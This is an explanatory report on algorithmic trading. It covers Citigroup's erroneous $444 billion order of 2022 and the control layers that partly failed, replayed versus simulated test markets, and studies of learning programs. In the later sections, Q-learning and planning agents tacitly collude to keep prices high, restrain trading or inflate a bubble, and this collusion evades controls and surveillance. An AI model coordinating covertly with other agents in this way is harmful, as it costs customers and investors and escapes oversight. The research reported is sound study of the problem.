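A longer halt at a public threshold does not always backfire. In March 2020, US share trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, and the index did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of them. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped, although the two countries' markets differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. An exchange can test its system alone to check that trading stops at 7%. To learn whether the threshold will draw prices towards it, the exchange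 needs a test in which the simulated traders are given the threshold.

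## Citigroup's mistaken sale of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. An execution algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. The main Stockholm share index briefly fell by 8%.

By then, Britain and the EU had required firms for more than four years to test their algorithms, block erroneous orders and monitor trading in real time. Most of Citigroup's several layers of control stopped something that morning. Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each traced the order through these layers in a *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

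### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a Citigroup trader planned to offset part of the bank's resulting risk by selling a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the bank's order management system.

The system accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,684, and the system created orders to sell 349 stocks across 13 countries.

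The trader then checked the total in only one field, which normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the correct total. An empty field would have been safer, because the default price produced a number that seemed to confirm the order.

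### How much each layer stopped

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | $444 billion (349 orders) |
| Hard blocks in the order management system | $248 billion (58 orders) | $196 billion (291 orders) |
| Entry to the algorithmic trading system | $7 billion (7 orders) | $189 billion (284 orders) |
| Suspensions during trading | $163 billion (242 orders) | $24.6 billion (42 orders) |

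According to the FCA's press release, controls blocked $255 billion. That figure combines the hard blocks with the seven orders that the algorithmic system refused because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday, not because of their size.

The suspensions came only after the algorithm had started selling. Four controls caused them. One, which limits how fast an order can send messages, appears to have caused many of the suspensions, since the PRA counted 234 alerts of that kind. By the time the trader cancelled the basket, the algorithm had sold at least some shares from 283 of the 284 orders.

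Overall, the automatic controls stopped about 94% of the erroneous value, and only about 0.3% of it led to trades. These percentages make the controls look more effective than they were because the original error was so large. The $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold was still 24 times what the trader had intended, and it cost the firm $48 million. The algorithm's slow schedule also helped limit the sales, because it spread them over the whole day and gave the trader time to notice. If the trader had not noticed, the 42 orders that no control had suspended would have continued trading.

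### Why no block caught the whole basket

The hard blocks in the order management system applied to each order separately. They stopped any order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. A basket of 349 orders could therefore total almost $700 billion without any order exceeding the $2 billion limit.

The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the firm never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled every order.

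Citigroup blocked orders for more than 95% of the shares that normally trade in a day if they went straight to an exchange, but this control was also missing for orders that went to an algorithm first. According to the FCA, the 95% limit would have stopped the entire basket, so every order in it must have exceeded that share of a normal day's trading. No algorithm can sell that much in a day without disturbing the price, even by trading gradually, which may be why the firm thought algorithms needed less protection.

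The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had never tested how an order flowed between them. Separate tests could confirm that the order management system blocked an order for $2.1 billion and that the algorithm sliced orders correctly, but they would not reveal that a basket worth $196 billion could pass from one to the other. Citigroup could have found this by sending an oversized basket through copies of all its systems, with no other traders present.

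In November 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors judged the automated pre-trade checks in electronic trading, and the monitoring of their alerts, to be effective. But in the same month they tested controls on the desk that later made the mistake and found only 61% of them effective. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls since 2018.

In May 2021, one layer of Citigroup's controls had failed because of a change meant to avoid duplicating another layer. Citigroup switched off a check in its order router because an earlier system already performed it. A software bug then disabled the router's controls on duplicate child orders, volume and price. The router generated more than a million child orders for a single share, at about 600 a second, until staff cancelled the parent order. The monitoring teams received no alerts because the disabled control could not send them.

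Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added a $4 billion block on baskets and the 95% limit for orders sent to algorithms. It also cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower order limit would not have been enough by itself, since 349 orders just below it could still total $87 billion. Even the basket limit is 69 times the sale the trader intended. A lower basket limit would catch smaller mistakes, but it would also block more of the large baskets that clients want to trade.

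### How the trader came to click through the warnings

At 8:56, a pop-up window listed 711 warning messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and the system did not require scrolling down first. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list.

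One of the soft blocks was a $100 million limit on the whole basket. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the system could not find the basket's total value.

A shorter list might not have been enough. After the override, another window showed the 291 remaining orders and their total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". That total should have led the trader to stop the sale, but it appeared after a check that had seemed to confirm the right amount, and the trader could dismiss the window with a click.

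Traders at Citigroup had also dismissed such windows before. In November 2020, another trader on the desk closed a pop-up about price limits and only later realised that the limits were slowing the trade. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and limit prices. Two internal reviews that year found that managers in parts of the share trading business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks, so the firm could not tell whether people still took the warnings seriously.

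### Why real-time monitoring was slow

The algorithmic trading system produced 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on scheduled leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. Eight minutes before the order, the team had handed its duties to a desk that mainly monitored trades for outside clients.

That desk did not escalate the alerts. When European prices fell, its staff called colleagues and checked newswires to find out why, although their monitoring system contained evidence that their own firm was selling.

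Another team independently watched for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. At 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, the team e-mailed the desk that had missed the original alerts. Nobody replied, and the team waited four hours before following up.

The trader found the error partly by chance. At 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly, the trader saw a large and rapidly growing short position in European shares. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket, succeeding at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after the algorithm had started.

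To find out what was happening, Nasdaq, which runs the Nordic exchanges, called the person Citigroup had registered as head of trading, but that person no longer held the job, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Nasdaq learned the reason for the fall more than an hour after it began, and only because it had contacted Citigroup.

### The algorithm and the other traders

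The FCA found that the algorithm performed as Citigroup expected. It divided each order into slices according to how much of the stock usually trades at different times of day. Because the slices followed usual rather than current volume, the algorithm was less prone to the feedback reported in the 2010 flash crash, when a fund's algorithm sold more as trading volume rose. Testing Citigroup's algorithm in isolation would have predicted its behaviour well. The instruction it received was wrong, and nobody had given it a way to detect the error.

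The holiday in Britain made the sales more disruptive. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that European markets had about a quarter less liquidity than normal. An algorithm set to make up 10% of a normal day's trading would make up about 13% if a quarter of that trading disappeared. This effect was small compared with the error in the order, but the holiday left fewer buyers for the shares being sold.

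Share prices in the Nordic countries fell the most. The main indices dropped by about 8% in Sweden, 7% in Finland and 6.5% in Denmark, while a broad index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4%. Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022) reported that the Stockholm index was down only 1.2% by 10:42 London time.

Some market participants blamed other programs for the size of the fall. John Plassard of Mirabaud, a Swiss financial firm, told Bloomberg that the real problem was the algorithms and stop orders that the mistake had set off. This is plausible, since Nasdaq said that algorithms accounted for about two-thirds of all trading, but Plassard gave no measurement to support it.

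No Nordic authority appears to have published an estimate of how far other algorithms amplified the fall. Nasdaq reported that turnover on its Nordic exchanges rose to about five times the average over eight minutes, but that figure includes Citigroup's own sales and the purchases by everyone who bought from it. Nasdaq also identified Citigroup as the largest seller and concluded that it had triggered the event. The British regulators wrote only that the sales coincided with the drop.

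The timing suggests that Citigroup's selling alone does not explain the price movements. The Nordic fall lasted about seven minutes, so prices had largely recovered by about 9:05 London time. Two minutes later, the trader saw that Citigroup's short position was still growing quickly. Buyers may have returned once they saw no news to justify the fall, as they did in 2010. Alternatively, Citigroup's controls may have suspended its Nordic orders by then while the bank kept selling elsewhere. An exchange that can rank the sellers could check which firms began to sell only after prices had dropped.

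One of Citigroup's controls did respond to the market, suspending an order when the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. Even at 5%, though, such a control acts only after prices have moved.

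### The fines

The FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined the group's German company €12,975,000 (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The company had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades*, 2024). Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange imposed a fine of 6 million kronor, and its Helsinki exchange imposed a fine of €350,000. The Helsinki disciplinary committee held that Citigroup's controls should have prevented the trader's mistake because it could easily happen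 again.

### New guidance on hard and soft blocks

After the crash, ESMA and national regulators sent a sample of investment firms questionnaires about their pre-trade controls. ESMA followed up on 11 January 2024 by launching a common supervisory action with the national regulators, a coordinated examination of firms across the EU (ESMA, 2024). It covered how firms set their limits, how they used hard and soft blocks, who oversaw the controls, and what happened when firms outsourced trading outside the EU. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024) lists the areas in full.

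ESMA announced the results in July 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Citigroup would have fitted that description in 2022, since its hard blocks were better in New York than in London.

In its February 2026 guidance, ESMA says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks. Traders may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance teams.

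ESMA is also concerned that a trader may split a blocked order to get it under the limit. For example, if the limit is $250 million and a hard block stops an order for $1 billion, the trader could enter five orders for $200 million each, and all five would pass. Citigroup's basket had a similar effect because it arrived already divided into 349 orders and the hard blocks did not check their total, although the trader did not try to evade a limit.

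ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override soft blocks, such as re-entering the order's details. But a trader who believed that 58 million was the right number could have typed it into the same wrong field again. If the trader had instead had to enter the order's total value in dollars, the system could have detected the mismatch between $58 million and its own figure of $444 billion, provided that it had a price for the index.

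Several soft blocks triggered together should also alert the staff who monitor trading, so that they can look for unusual activity. This would have helped at Citigroup only if someone had been watching for the alerts and had the authority to act. ESMA further expects firms to count how often their controls are triggered and to retest them after a major change in market conditions. Following this advice would have given a firm reason to re-examine the 15% price threshold when the volatility of early 2020 subsided.

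## Replayed markets and simulated markets as test environments

A test on recorded data would have predicted the behaviour of Citigroup's algorithm in 2022 well. It would have been less accurate for the algorithm blamed in the 2010 flash crash, which could sell several times faster in a market that responded to its trades than in a replay of recorded data. A firm choosing a test environment needs to know how large such a difference might be for its own algorithm, and whether a simulated market can reveal it.

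### The isolated-test error

Let a stand for an algorithm and e for a recorded environment, such as one day's orders for one share. L(a, e) is the result of running the algorithm in that environment, for example the price it pays or its profit. In live trading, other traders respond to the algorithm, so the environment becomes e(a). The isolated-test error is the difference between the two results:

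isolated-test error = L(a, e(a)) − L(a, e)

Adding more recorded data doesn't remove this error, which usually grows with the size of the order.

Price impact, the price movement that an order causes, shows how large the error can be. A common rule estimates it from a square root:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), Q is the size of the order, V is the day's total trading volume, and Y is a constant estimated from data. Suppose a fund buys 5% of a day's volume in a share with a daily volatility of 2%. If Y is 1, the impact is 2% × √0.05, or about 0.45%.

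That is how far the price has moved by the end of the order. The fund pays less than this on average, because its first child orders trade before most of the movement. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) notes that impact also follows a square root while the order is in progress, so the average extra cost is about two-thirds of the final impact. This comes to 0.30%, or $30,000 on a $10 million order. A replay that fills every order at the recorded price leaves out this cost. If the fund expected to gain 0.2% from each trade, the strategy would look profitable in the replay but lose money in the market.

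The rule has strong support. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), Sato and Kanazawa examined all liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, using eight years of records that distinguished between trading accounts. The exponent averaged 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same pattern in Apple's shares. The constant Y varies more. Sato and Kanazawa's average of 0.842 would reduce the impact in the example to 0.38%, and the value near 0.5 usually found in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) would reduce it to 0.22%.

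Splitting the order differently may not help much. According to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), average impact depends mainly on the total volume traded rather than the schedule, as long as the order isn't too large a share of trading while it is being executed.

A firm would struggle to measure this cost from a few live trades, because ordinary price movements hide it. If each order takes a full day and daily price movements are 2%, the firm needs about 80 orders before an average impact of 0.45% is two standard errors from zero. Pilot trades a hundredth of the size have a tenth of the impact, so the firm would need about 8,000 of them.

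### Replay and simulation in the same software

In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) ran market replay and interactive simulation in the same open-source simulator, ABIDES. They used both to study what happens to the price after a single large order.

The replay used three programs: one acted as the exchange and matched orders, one submitted recorded orders at their original times, and one placed the experimental order. The recording covered an hour of trading in one share and contained 86,615 events. This method is more sophisticated than filling orders at the recorded price, because the experimental order used up real offers in the order book and so moved the price immediately.

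In 100 separate runs at different times, the researchers bought twice the number of shares available at the best price. They did the same with sales, and also tried orders from half to ten times the available number. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. Larger orders generally moved the price further, and it took longer to return.

In a replay, the price gradually returns to its recorded level because the recorded orders come from traders who never saw the algorithm's trades. Suppose an algorithm buys every share on offer at $100.00, which leaves $100.05 as the lowest offer. If someone on the recorded day added an offer at $100.00 a second later, the replay adds it again, although a real seller who saw the purchase might ask for more.

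For the interactive simulation, Balch and colleagues created 100 background traders of a simple type that economists call "zero intelligence". Each trader repeats these steps:

1. It arrives at a random time, cancels its old orders and receives an imprecise estimate of what the share is worth.
2. It combines this with its earlier estimates to update its own valuation.
3. It chooses at random whether to buy or sell, and picks a price that would give it a certain profit.
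4. If the best price in the order book already offers enough of that profit, it trades at once. Otherwise its order waits in the book.

The experimental trader then bought or sold everything available within 1% of the best price. The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with this order and once without it, which nobody can do in a real market. Any difference in price between the two runs therefore came from the order and the responses to it.

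In the simulation, the price settled at a new level. The order had changed what the background traders held, which changed how much they would pay for more shares. Some of them also accepted the new best prices instead of waiting for their preferred ones. Balch and colleagues considered this lasting effect closer to existing models of impact but did not conclude that simulation was the better method.

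The replay didn't show any lasting response to an order, so a firm that relied on it would underestimate the cost of a second order placed soon after. The simulation included a response, but real traders might respond differently or by a different amount. The two experiments also used different markets and order sizes, so their results don't give a numerical estimate of the error from testing an algorithm in isolation for any real share.

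Replay remains in use partly because it is simpler. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) tests its trading methods on recorded order books and acknowledges that the replay omits how other traders would adjust their quotes. Replay is reasonable for small orders, but the results do not carry over to large ones.

### How well tests have predicted later results

A live result can differ from a test even if the market ignores the algorithm, because the future differs from the recorded past. If e′ is the later environment without the algorithm, the total gap has two parts:

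L(a, e′(a)) − L(a, e) = [L(a, e′) − L(a, e)] + [L(a, e′(a)) − L(a, e′)]

The first bracket covers changed conditions and overfitting (tuning an algorithm to chance patterns in the old data). The second bracket is the isolated-test error in the new conditions. Most of the evidence concerns the first.

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 algorithms that users had developed on Quantopian, an online platform for designing trading strategies. A backtest is a test of a strategy on past data, often scored by the Sharpe ratio, which divides return by risk. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in performance on later data. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for strategies that their designers had backtested more often, which is what overfitting would produce. A machine-learning model that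 used many features of each backtest explained 17% of the variation, so the backtests contained some useful information that the Sharpe ratio missed.

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a designer can produce an impressive backtest through overfitting after trying a fairly small number of variants. For instance, if a designer tries 20 independent strategies that have no value, there is a 64% chance that at least one achieves a result that each had only a 1-in-20 chance of achieving. An interactive simulation wouldn't prevent this, since a designer can also overfit to simulated traders.

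Professionally marketed strategies show a similar decline. In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) compared how 1,726 strategies sold by ten financial institutions performed before and after launch. Adjusted to the same level of risk, their average return fell from 4.1% a year in the twelve months before launch to 1.0% in the twelve months after. Liu attributes most of the backtests' apparent predictive value to favourable conditions shared by strategies of the same type before launch.

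Liu also looked for signs of crowding, in which similar strategies compete for the same profits. The number of similar strategies launched in the same year did not by itself predict how far returns fell. This is only weak evidence against interaction, because a count of launches does not measure how much money was invested in each strategy. The returns also exclude transaction costs, where price impact would appear most directly.

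Measuring the second bracket requires comparing a test with live trading over the same dates. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*. They ran 14 AI methods for trading cryptocurrencies in paper trading, where an exchange processes orders placed with pretend money, from June to September 2026. They then backtested the same methods on the same period.

A simple neural network gained 30% in a backtest on 2025 data but lost 46% in a backtest on summer 2026 and 47% in paper trading that summer. Almost all of the decline therefore came from the change of period rather than the change of test environment. Across the 14 methods, backtest and paper-trading returns for the same dates differed by an average of 6.25 percentage points, and ten methods did better in paper trading. A method based on the language model Qwen had the largest gap, 26 points. Part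 of that gap may have arisen because a language model can make different decisions when run again.

Yu and colleagues also traded four of the methods with real money for four weeks. Three earned less than in paper trading over the same dates, by up to 6.4 points. The average difference between the intended and obtained prices was about six times as large as in paper trading, although delays were only slightly longer. Paper trading predicted the live returns only about 9% more accurately than the backtests did.

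This comparison separates the effect of a different period from the effect of a different environment better than the older studies do. But four methods over four weeks are a small sample, and the live results mix the effects of other traders' responses, delays and a limited supply of offers. None of these studies measures the isolated-test error separately. The evidence that tests predict profits poorly is strong, but it should not count as evidence that interaction is the reason.

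### Whether simulated traders resemble real ones

An interactive simulation can directly measure how traders respond to an algorithm, but the traders are simulated, and a tester cannot check them against rivals' real strategies because those are secret. A dangerous algorithm may pass if the simulated traders are too patient, and a harmless one may fail if they panic too easily.

One reply is that people have reason to trust a simulator if it reproduces known statistical patterns. In real markets, for example, very large price moves are more common than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent periods cluster together. Researchers can also build the simulator from market data instead of inventing individual traders.

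Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, took this approach with two years of data on four American stocks. Their simulator summarises the order book by two numbers, the gap between the best buying and selling prices and the imbalance. The imbalance is the number of shares wanted at the best buying price minus the number offered at the best selling price, divided by their sum. With 300 shares wanted and 100 offered, the imbalance is 200/400, or 0.5.

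The program looks up how often a new order, a cancellation or a trade followed that state in the real data, and uses those frequencies as probabilities to draw the next event. It then draws a size and a waiting time, updates the book and starts again. Orders from the strategy being tested go into the same book, where they change the imbalance and therefore the probabilities of later events.

The basic version matched the real mix of events and the average volatility, although it produced too few extreme price moves. But it responded wrongly to large orders. In real markets, a large buy order pushes the price up quickly at first and then more slowly, and the price partly falls back afterwards. The simulator reproduced neither pattern. A simulator can therefore look realistic before the algorithm under test starts trading and still give misleading results about that algorithm.

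A recording of a market matches every pattern in the recorded data but does not respond to the algorithm being tested. Statistical resemblance can therefore help testers reject a bad simulator, but it cannot show that a simulator responds correctly.

Noble and colleagues next calibrated the response itself. They added a running total of recent buying minus selling, which fades over time and makes trades in the opposite direction more likely. They adjusted its strength until the average impact of a large order came close to a theoretical curve. They then used the simulator to test a strategy that traded on a predictive signal. When they left out the strategy's own impact, its profit kept rising as they allowed larger positions, but when they included the impact, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain size. The gap between the two profit curves is an estimate of the isolated-test error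 at each position size.

That estimate is only as good as the curve the researchers chose, because they built the response into the simulator. They suggest using a firm's own trading records where possible. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) uses an artificial market to check a method of measuring impact. This check needs less realism, because the researchers know the true impact in their market and can see whether the method recovers it.

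Generative models offer a way to simulate a market without building in its response to orders. These neural networks learn to predict the next message in a stream of orders, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training produces realistic price impact. They inserted 100 buy or sell orders into the markets generated by five models, for each of five American shares, and measured how the price moved.

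A second run of each test hid the inserted orders from the model. The orders still used up offers in the book, but the model generated later messages as if the orders had never been placed. For every model and every share, the price moved at least three times as far when the model could see the orders. The models had learned to respond to orders without being instructed to. In a plain replay, the orders had no consistent impact on the price.

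But the size and shape of the response were wrong. For shares in the chipmaker AMD, the models' impact was 4 to 17 times what studies of real markets suggest, and it grew too steeply with order size. Real prices typically reverse about a third of their movement soon after a large order ends, but the simulated prices showed no credible recovery. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively blame the models' short memory. Most of the models had trained on sequences of 500 messages, while an inserted order in AMD lasted about 40,000 messages.

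The models whose output looked most like real data did not reliably respond most realistically, and for Microsoft's shares the ranking was nearly reversed. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that current models are unsuitable for training algorithms to execute large orders. An algorithm tuned in such a market would probably trade too cautiously, because it would learn to avoid costs that don't exist in real markets.

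These studies answer part of the objection. Testers can insert a standard order and compare the response with the square-root rule, as well as judging whether the simulated traders seem plausible. But the rule describes average responses, mostly in ordinary conditions. A simulator could satisfy it and still be wrong about a day like 6 May 2010, when buyers disappeared within minutes. Regulators care most about such days, and there are few of them to calibrate against.

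### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Suitable test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the algorithm follow its specification on given inputs? | Market replay, with invented data for rare conditions | How others will respond |
| Does the strategy still work on data its designer has not seen? | Replay of later data, or paper trading | Future conditions, and trading at full size |
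| What will a large order cost? | Replay with an added impact formula, or a simulation calibrated to real impact | Costs when buyers or sellers are scarce |
| Could the algorithm make a price fall worse? | Interactive simulation with several different groups of traders | Whether any group resembles the real market |

Replay is better for the first two questions, because a simulation would add guesses about other traders without making the answer more reliable. A formula is often enough for the third if the firm needs only an average cost. Replay cannot answer the fourth question, which arises from the EU's requirement that an algorithm not contribute to disorderly trading.

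A firm should vary the simulated traders as well as the market conditions. Suppose an algorithm deepens a price fall by 1% when half the other traders are patient buyers, and by 12% when only a tenth are. The firm can't tell which figure applies to next month's market, but it has learned that the algorithm depends on patient buyers, and it can add a rule that slows the algorithm's selling when those buyers leave. If the algorithm had passed with every group, the firm would know only that it had not yet simulated the traders who could make the algorithm fail.

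## Learning algorithms that keep prices high only in each other's company

The crashes of 2010 and 2022 drew attention because prices moved violently, but algorithms can also cause harm while a market stays calm. Two programs with different owners, each designed to maximize only its own firm's profit, can learn to keep prices high without exchanging a message. Customers then pay more, even though neither program malfunctions and nothing happens that would trigger a price collar or a circuit breaker.

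Economists call this algorithmic collusion. Most experiments on it use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the rewards its actions bring. Some traders already use reinforcement learning. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it, and that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them to trade live.

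### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a state, such as the prices that two competing firms charged in the last round, and each column is an action, such as a price to charge now. The cell where they meet holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, from taking that action in that state. After every round the program updates one cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

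Here s is the state, a is the action taken, π is the profit just earned and s′ is the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the next state's row. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts, and the learning rate α sets how much each new result changes the old estimate.

Suppose the old estimate is 5.00, the firm earns 0.30, and the best estimate in the new row is 5.20. If δ is 0.95 and α is 0.15, the term in brackets is 0.30 + 4.94 = 5.24, and the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

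The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it might never discover a better one. These random choices become rarer over time. Nothing in the rule refers to competitors or cooperation, but the estimate includes what follows an action, so it can come to reflect how a rival responds.

### Two sellers that learn to punish a price cut

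In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two such programs set prices for similar products over repeated rounds. Each could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembered only the last round's prices. Each program's table therefore had 225 states, one for each pair of last-round prices, and 3,375 cells, one for each price it could choose in each state. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and counted learning as complete when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

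They measured the outcome as a profit gain:

profit gain = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

In this formula, π is the average profit per firm after learning. The competitive profit, πN, is what each firm earns when neither could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly profit, πM, is what each earns when the two set prices together to maximize their combined profit. A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion.

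The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and was 85% in the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely.

To check whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly and missed a chance to undercut each other, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program lowered its price to about 1.54. The two then climbed back to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the second program's response made the original cut unprofitable.

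The programs priced much more competitively when they could not support such a scheme. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a cut, and their profit gain was small. The gain also fell to 16% when the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, which made future losses matter less. Up to about 12 percentage points of any gain can come from the coarse price grid, because the nearest available price may be above the exact competitive one.

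### Testing one seller without the other

A tester could feed one trained program a recording of its rival's prices and learn how it responds to every pair of past prices. The program would answer a low price with a low price, as a competitive seller also does. The harm comes from how this response changes the rival's incentives, which this test can't show because the recorded prices are fixed.

Even a test against a live partner may not reveal the problem. Calvano and colleagues took programs that had finished learning, paired them with new partners and switched off random exploration. The average profit gain dropped at once from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain then rose quickly and settled somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A short test against an unfamiliar partner would have found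 fairly competitive prices and missed the rise that followed.

### Speculators that trade too little

Traders in a financial market collude by holding back their orders so that the price reveals less of what they know, not by posting a high price. Dou and colleagues studied this in a simulated market with two speculators who both know what an asset is worth. The other participants are a market maker, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news but buy more when the price is low.

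A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers and no noise, shows why holding back is profitable. An asset normally worth $10 is about to be worth $12, and each share bought raises the price by one cent.

| What the two speculators do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 67 each | $11.33 | $44 each |
| Both hold back | 50 each | $11.00 | $50 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 50 and 75 | $11.25 | $38 and $56 |

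Each speculator earns 12.5% more when both hold back, but each could earn still more by cheating. When both hold back, the market price also reflects only half of the news, compared with two-thirds under competition.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, which settled on restrained trading in two ways. One, which economists call a price-trigger strategy, depends on the last price. When there are few noise traders and many investors who ignore news, a large price move is good evidence that somebody traded aggressively. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate move and aggressively after a large one, and the aggressive trading lowered profits for both.

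The researchers revealed the trigger by adding a surprise order from the noise traders. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next round and a weaker one in the round after. Neither speculator had cheated, but their programs responded to the price and had no information about who had moved it.

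In this market the speculators' profit gain was about 75%, which corresponds to profits roughly 10% higher than under competition. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the gain fell to zero.

The other route is a bias in learning, which appears when noise dominates prices or when few investors ignore news. Suppose a large order earns money on average, but noise traders buy at the same moment and push the price up, so the program makes a heavy loss. It lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and rarely tries one again, so the estimate stays too low. After a lucky gain the estimate is too high, but the program then repeats the order often enough to correct it. Over time the program stops placing aggressive orders, because their results vary most.

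When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively in such a market, it earned more and its partner lost money, but the partner did not respond in later rounds, so nothing was deterring either program from trading more. They call collusion through learning bias "artificial stupidity" and collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence". Under Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a scheme of reward and punishment, the learning bias would not count as collusion.

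The effect on the market was much the same either way. Higher excess profits came with lower liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price), less informative prices and larger pricing errors. In the low-noise market, the investors who ignored news bore almost all of the cost.

An isolated test could show that a program trades less than would be most profitable against a fixed recording. But it couldn't show whether the cause was a learning bias or a price-trigger strategy, because recorded rivals never retaliate. The difference matters because better training might correct a learning bias, and the program's owner would have a reason to pay for it. A price-trigger strategy is already close to the most profitable response to the other program, so its owner has no such reason.

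Pre-trade controls would not help either, because they block orders that are too large, and these orders are too small to trigger them. Market abuse surveillance flags suspicious orders or messages, and there may be none here.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair point about legal blame, since competition law mostly looks for communication or shared intent. It matters less to a tester, who wants to know whether prices are worse when two programs trade together.

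### Speculators that plan ahead

Q-learning programs of this kind do not plan explicitly. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) gave simulated speculators planning modules that predict how current trades will change future opportunities. The market also contained feedback traders, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen.

When feedback trading was strong, the speculators learned, again without communicating, to inflate a bubble together and then sell to the feedback traders. Goldstein (2026), presenting this work to a European Central Bank forum, described coordinated selling that led to a crash-like reversal and higher volatility.

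The simpler speculators did harm by trading too little, but the planning ones did it by trading too much at first, so a test that looked only for unusually small orders would miss the bubble. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that neither automated rules nor a review of the designers' intentions can detect coordination that nobody asked for.

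### German petrol stations

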